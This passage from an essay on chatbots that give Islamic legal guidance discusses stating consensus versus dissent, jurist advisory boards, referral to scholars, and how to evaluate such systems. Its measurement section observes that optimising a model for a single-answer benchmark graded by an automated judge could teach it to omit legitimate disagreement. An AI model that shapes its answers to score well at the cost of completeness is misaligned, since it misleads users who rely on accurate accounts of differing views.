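A chatbot can also present a dispute where there is hardly any. Kadous proposes that a model should first check whether experts legitimately disagree or have reached something close to consensus, and state any consensus plainly. The test works well for one of his examples, vaccines. His other example is whether Israel's actions in Gaza are genocide, on which he thinks international bodies have converged. But the provisional orders he cites from the International Court of Justice did not decide that question, and several governments reject the charge. People who accept his test can therefore still disagree about when a dispute has ended.

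Religious bodies have the same problem with their own disputes. A chatbot would mislead users if it gave the few modern writers who let a Muslim woman marry a non-Muslim man the same weight as the four schools, but leaving these dissenters out would help to keep them marginal. The best compromise is probably to name who holds each view and say how widely jurists accept it. The chatbot could state that all four schools forbid the marriage and then name the modern scholars who disagree.

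Somebody must still decide which dissenters to include. Ahmad recommends boards of jurists to advise developers and review changes to a model, and a way for scholars to correct errors. A state could easily fill such a board with its own officials. Qatar's ministry also has an AI system that scores Friday sermons on nine criteria, including the strength of their evidence and the authenticity of their content. Its mosques director says this helps preachers improve and is not a monitoring tool. Even so, imams who want good scores may begin to preach alike. A board would be easier to trust if it published the opinions it rejected and its reasons, so that other scholars could object.

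Referral can also send people to bad clergy. A woman with a violent husband needs a domestic-violence service or the police before she needs a ruling on divorce, and the chatbot should say so. For less urgent matters, it should offer several scholars, including some outside the person's congregation and, where possible, women. The operator should investigate complaints about the scholars it lists. But someone must decide who qualifies for the list, which raises the same problem as choosing dissenters.

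### Measuring success

Common tests would penalise the answer about rain. Fanar-Sadiq's developers report that it answered 65.4 per cent of the questions in IslamicFaithQA correctly, compared with 56.6 per cent for the best commercial model. Each question has one reference answer, and a language model marks a reply correct only if it contains that answer and nothing that contradicts it. If the reference said that rain permits joining the sunset and night prayers, a reply that also gave the Hanafi view might be marked wrong. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges may miss legitimate disagreement. Training a model to do well on such a test could teach it to leave out disagreement.

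Better measures would follow the design:

| Aim | Measure |
|---|---|
| Show disagreement | Share of recognised positions that the answer includes and attributes correctly |
| Avoid inventing it | Share of settled questions on which the answer reports a false dispute |
| Keep communities distinct | Whether users in Turkey and Indonesia get answers that fit local practice |
| Refer the right cases | Share of new and personal cases referred, and share of referrals that were needless |
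| Reach a scholar | Share of referred users who got a reply, and how long it took |
| Support new rulings | Number of logged questions that received a signed, published answer |

Alongside these measures, designers should test whether users understood the guidance. Guidance is not useful if someone reads three positions on rain and still cannot say what to do next. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for this test because people may like a wrong answer that excuses them from an obligation.

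Nobody seems to have published a trial of these designs with believers. A simple trial could randomly assign users of an existing service to get either its usual answers or the fuller answers with a personal referral. If 10 per cent of the first group contacted a scholar, researchers would need about 690 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent in the second. A service with 1.9 million uses could recruit that many quickly.

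Effects on the variety of believers' views would be harder to measure. People who pray together discuss what they have read, so researchers would need to randomise whole congregations and ask their members about the same disputed rulings before and after the trial. They would also need enough muftis willing to answer the logged questions, and would have to continue for years to see whether those questions led to new rulings.
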